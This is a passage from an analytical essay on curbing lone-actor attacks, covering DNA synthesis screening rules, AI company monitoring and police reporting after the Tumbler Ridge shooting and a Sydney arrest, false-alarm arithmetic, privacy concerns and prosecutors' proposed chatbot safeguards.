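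The pause covers only Anthropic's models, so its effect on attackers depends on which other models they can use. Amodei says in the same essay that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a competitor releases an equally strong model with weaker filters, the pause will mostly have hurt Anthropic's own customers. If the other leading companies hold their models to the same standard, an attacker without inside access would have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

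## What do controls on materials and reports to police add?

The main weakness of Anthropic's pause is that it covers only one company's models. A government can avoid this weakness by controlling materials that an attacker needs whichever model he uses. An AI company can also look for attackers among its users and report them to the police, instead of just leaving them to switch to a competitor.

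### The same order, whichever model

Someone who wants to make a virus might get instructions from Claude, an altered open-weight model or a textbook, but would need the same materials whatever the source. One of them is DNA, which biologists order online from companies that make it to a customer's design. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this synthesis step as the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material.

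Suppose 100 people are looking for such instructions. Forty of them ask one company's model, which refuses them all, but 30 of the 40 get equally good help elsewhere, so 90 people end up with instructions. If all 90 order DNA and suppliers turn away 70% of them, the suppliers stop 63 people. If the AI company had refused nobody, the suppliers would have stopped 70 of the 100. The share is the same because suppliers check the order and the customer, and don't need to know which model the customer used.

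A control on materials also affects people who don't need AI. In Righetti's model of epidemics, if checks on materials stopped half of all attempts, the yearly chance of an epidemic would fall by half, as much as it did with perfect deterrence in the earlier illustration. These checks would not stop a researcher who already has a dangerous pathogen through his job, as Ivins did.

### How a supplier checks an order

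Software first compares the ordered DNA sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert judges whether it is a real concern. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. The supplier can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and tell the authorities.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these checks to the early 2000s. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the manufacturer Blue Heron agreed to test screening software, and in 2009 it and four other manufacturers formed a consortium with a common protocol. Cost has been a problem from the start. Early software raised many false alarms that experts had to examine, and the price of DNA was falling so fast that little money was left to pay for their time.

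Epstein and colleagues also cover a study in which researchers placed a test order for DNA with 38 providers, and 36 filled it. The industry replied that the customer was legitimate. That objection is reasonable, because half of the check concerns who the customer is, and a supplier that trusts a genuine researcher might still turn away a stranger. But when 36 of 38 providers filled the order, it is hard to argue that voluntary checks were enough. The study predates the current American policy, and it measured whether suppliers would ship DNA, not whether a buyer could make a virus from it.

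A blocked customer can try another supplier, much as a blocked chatbot user can try another chatbot. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies to make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which suppliers might let an order through, and this uncertainty would add deterrence by denial.

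Suppliers that report refused orders also make it much harder for a persistent buyer to get round the control. Suppose 80% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order and the buyer chooses among them at random. If a refusal has no consequences, he can keep trying, and his chance of success within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the first refusal leads to his arrest, his chance is 20%.

Nobody can measure how many attacks screening has prevented, because no lone attacker is known to have made a virus from ordered DNA. The case for screening, like the case for restricting AI, rests on reasoning about what an attacker needs. Support for screening is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and executives at several DNA manufacturers signed FAI's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories point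 out that the case doesn't depend on any view of AI, since scientists and governments have recognised the danger for decades.

Both industries have something to gain from a legal requirement. It would cost AI companies little, and it would stop careless DNA suppliers from undercutting those that already pay for checks. The signatories also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous order to its source. They say that knowing orders can be traced deters misuse, which is plausible for a scientist with a career to protect but less so for someone who expects to die in his attack.

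### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that a federal agency has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in a laboratory. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

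A lone actor is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy affects him only if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers. They may well do so, but the policy doesn't require it. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would strengthen the rules, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants legislators to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. Both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless they pass before then.

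The United Kingdom published detailed but voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* adds that no binding global standard exists, so how closely a supplier examines an order can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous the order is.

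American law could still affect suppliers abroad, because buyers in the United States account for roughly 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide and foreign suppliers would have to meet American requirements to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. A rule about AI models would be much harder to extend abroad in this way, because people can download an open-weight model without buying anything from a supplier that wants access to the American market.

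### When there is nothing to control

A cyberattack needs a computer and an internet connection, which billions of people already have. No supplier sells anything that only an attacker would want, so governments have to rely on restricting AI models, fixing software, punishing offenders and preparing to recover from attacks. This is a serious limit on material controls, because cyberattack is also where AI most clearly increases what one person can do.

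Many conventional attacks are also hard to prevent by controlling materials. Governments can license guns and, as the EU does, restrict the ingredients of explosives, but they can't keep knives and vehicles from everyone who might misuse them. Controls on materials work best when an attack depends on something that few people need and few companies sell.

### What monitoring does

Some AI companies use software to look for signs of planned violence in users' conversations. Employees review what it flags, and they may ban the user or tell the police. This is interdiction, which depends on identifying a particular person, while access restriction does not. It can stop someone whom the threat of punishment wouldn't deter because he doesn't care what happens to him afterwards.

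Monitoring can also strengthen deterrence, but only among people who know about it. Planners who know that a company may report them have more reason to expect arrest, and the certainty of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. Monitoring may even deter some people who intend to die in the attack, because they may fear arrest before they can carry it out.

A chatbot company may see warning signs that nobody else can. Lone actors sometimes tell another person their plans, and that person can report them. The magazine Mother Jones points out that the public can notice and report a threat on social media, but usually only the company can see a chatbot conversation. If the company does nothing, probably nobody else will learn of the threat.

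### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had written extensively about scenarios involving gun violence. Several employees debated whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because its leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and a staff member at a secondary school. She died by suicide at the scene. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police two days later.

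She had got round the ban by using a second account. OpenAI told Canadian legislators that it discovered this account only after the shooting, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Canadian authorities say she plotted the attack for months using ChatGPT. But when Mother Jones investigated, it was still unclear how she had used the second account and why OpenAI had missed it, and nobody had published the conversations from June 2025, so we can't tell how much either account helped her.

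Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that experts in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases. The company can also now refer a user to the police even if the conversation doesn't reveal the target, method and time of an attack. OpenAI said that it would report the June 2025 account under the new rules, and that it was improving its detection of people who return after a ban.

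A report in June might not have prevented the shooting, because the police already knew about her. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they had also taken guns from the house and later returned them, although she used different guns in the attack. She had also spent time in hospital against her will. Knowing all this, the police might have taken her threats in ChatGPT more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers, who saw only the conversations. But they might also have simply added the report to her file.

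The case does show the problems with banning someone and telling nobody. Bans are easy to get around, and a threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often do so and continue. A ban can also end the company's chance to watch what the person does next. A Canadian law enforcement source suspected that OpenAI had wanted to limit its own risk, even if the user moved to "some alternative chatbot".

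### The Sydney arrest

On 18 October 2026, police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man who had allegedly told Claude that he would go to a nearby shopping centre "right now" and shoot up the local childcare centre. He had also mentioned one of the men accused of the Bondi Beach attack. Interpol had flagged the conversations, according to *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026). Police charged him with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend.

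In court the next day, prosecutors said the result could be "catastrophic" if the man were released on bail and broke the conditions. They argued that the conversations showed what was in his mind, and that he intended to start murdering people as the Bondi attackers had. His lawyer replied that there was "no weight behind" the words. He said the man had been trying to use Claude to treat an ear infection and had lashed out under stress. The man had no criminal record and had lived in Australia for more than 17 years. He remained in custody for a mental health assessment.

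The public can't yet tell whether the police prevented a massacre or arrested a man for an outburst. He is charged over what he wrote, not with preparing an attack. It is unclear how Interpol got the conversations and whether Anthropic supplied them, according to 凤凰网's *悉尼一男子告诉Claude“自己想枪击托儿所”，被警方逮捕* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s reporting. The man's lawyer said he had believed the conversations were private. If so, the prospect of a report to police could not have deterred him.

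Anthropic is known to have made the report in two other recent cases. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office. In the other case, a man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters. The company passed his details to the FBI, and the Korean police who visited him found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. He may never have intended to do anything, though the absence of materials doesn't prove that.

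All three people allegedly made open threats, which are easier to detect than careful planning. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest, which someone might also ask to avoid a queue. According to Mother Jones, he had also written about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in the courts. Together, these look far more worrying than any one of them alone. If the accusation is true, his question about the courts also suggests that he had thought about punishment before the attack and that it did not deter him.

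### Ninety planners and 100,000 innocent people

Like a filter that blocks dangerous questions, a detector will mostly flag innocent people if real planners are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags

100 × 90% = 90 planners

99,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000 innocent people

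Only about one flagged person in 1,100 is planning an attack. If the company reported everyone it flagged and the police spent two hours on each report, the police would need about 200,000 hours, or more than 2,000 hours for each person planning an attack.

Human review can help a great deal. The table shows the results if reviewers forward 80% of real cases and 1% of false ones, and if they use a looser standard and forward 95% of real cases and 5% of false ones.

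| Who decides what to report | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Innocent people per planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| Detector, then strict review | 72 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Detector, then looser review | 86 | 5,000 | 58 |

Under the looser standard, the police hear about roughly 14 more planners and 4,000 more innocent people, or nearly 300 innocent people for each additional planner. OpenAI made a similar change after Tumbler Ridge but has not published figures that would show the actual ratio. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a report. A quiet records check does little harm, but sending armed officers to someone's door could traumatise or even kill them.

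The table probably overstates how well human review works. It assumes that reviewers can tell real from false cases equally well whatever the detector has flagged, but reviewers and the detector judge the same conversation, so convincing fiction may mislead both. Police and mental health workers can do better because they can look for other evidence, such as a recent gun purchase or a worried relative. That is a reason to send them more uncertain cases, but doing so would also mean investigating more people who have done nothing wrong.

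Companies should need much stronger evidence to report someone to the police than to refuse a request, because a mistaken report can bring officers to an innocent person's home. A user who is mistakenly refused usually loses only an answer.

### Privacy and unmonitored models

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and may stop doing so if they think the police will hear about it. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports a warning that monitoring could discourage people from seeking mental health support. This could make violence more likely if some of them would otherwise have calmed down or accepted a suggestion to get help. Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer, argues that compulsory monitoring of private conversations could violate constitutional rights.

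Therapists in many places must warn the likely victim of a credible threat, and some lawyers ask whether AI companies should have the same duty. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, replies that therapists are trained to assess threats and answer to strict professional standards, while AI companies have no such training or standards. She adds that software may flag members of minority groups too often because its training data is biased. Under current American law, AI companies probably have no duty to warn, because courts have not recognised a special relationship between a chatbot and its user.

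Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist working out a fictional murder from a person planning a real one. He thinks companies can identify a credible threat only from a pattern across several conversations. Looking for such patterns would probably reduce false alarms, and it might have helped with the questions from Florida State University. But the company would have to keep and analyse more of what each user writes, which makes the privacy problem worse. Some people propose independent bodies that would assess possible threats and reveal users' identities only when necessary. At a minimum, companies could tell users when they monitor conversations and when they might contact the police.

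If companies are open about monitoring, however, some planners will move to an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can see what they write. Suppose secret monitoring would lead the police to 72 of 100 planners, as in the strict version of the table, and the police stop everyone they hear about. Suppose also that once the monitoring becomes known, 30 planners give up, 40 move to an open-weight model and 30 stay. The police then hear about 22 of those who stay, so 52 of the 100 no longer pose a threat, compared with 72 under secret monitoring. If only ten moved and 60 stayed, the total would be 73.

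These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many planners would switch to a private model. Companies couldn't keep monitoring secret for long, since arrests lead to court hearings and news stories. People who write threats in anger are unlikely to set up a private model first, while someone who plans for months has time to do so. Monitoring should therefore work better against impulsive attackers than against patient ones, who may be more dangerous if the weapon is hard to make.

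### What the prosecutors want

On 3 December 2026, a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies for five safeguards, in letters signed by 21 American prosecutors (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026). The prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to modify a firearm illegally or buy one without a background check. They also want chatbots to switch to a "crisis protocol" when a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user calls the conversation a role play.

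They also want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. Finally, companies should publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them for as long as the service runs. The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others.

The letters request meetings and create no legal obligation, but the proposals are fairly well targeted. Requiring signs of both firearms and intent would exclude most hunters and most novelists, though it would miss people who hide their intent. Reviewers could refer someone who may be ill rather than dangerous to a crisis team instead of the police. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to tell the police about users who were at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. A crisis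 team might be a less intrusive way than the police to help these users.

Withholding information, as requested, would also protect an existing control on materials. Background checks are meant to keep guns from people whom the law considers dangerous, and they are less effective if a chatbot will explain how to avoid them.
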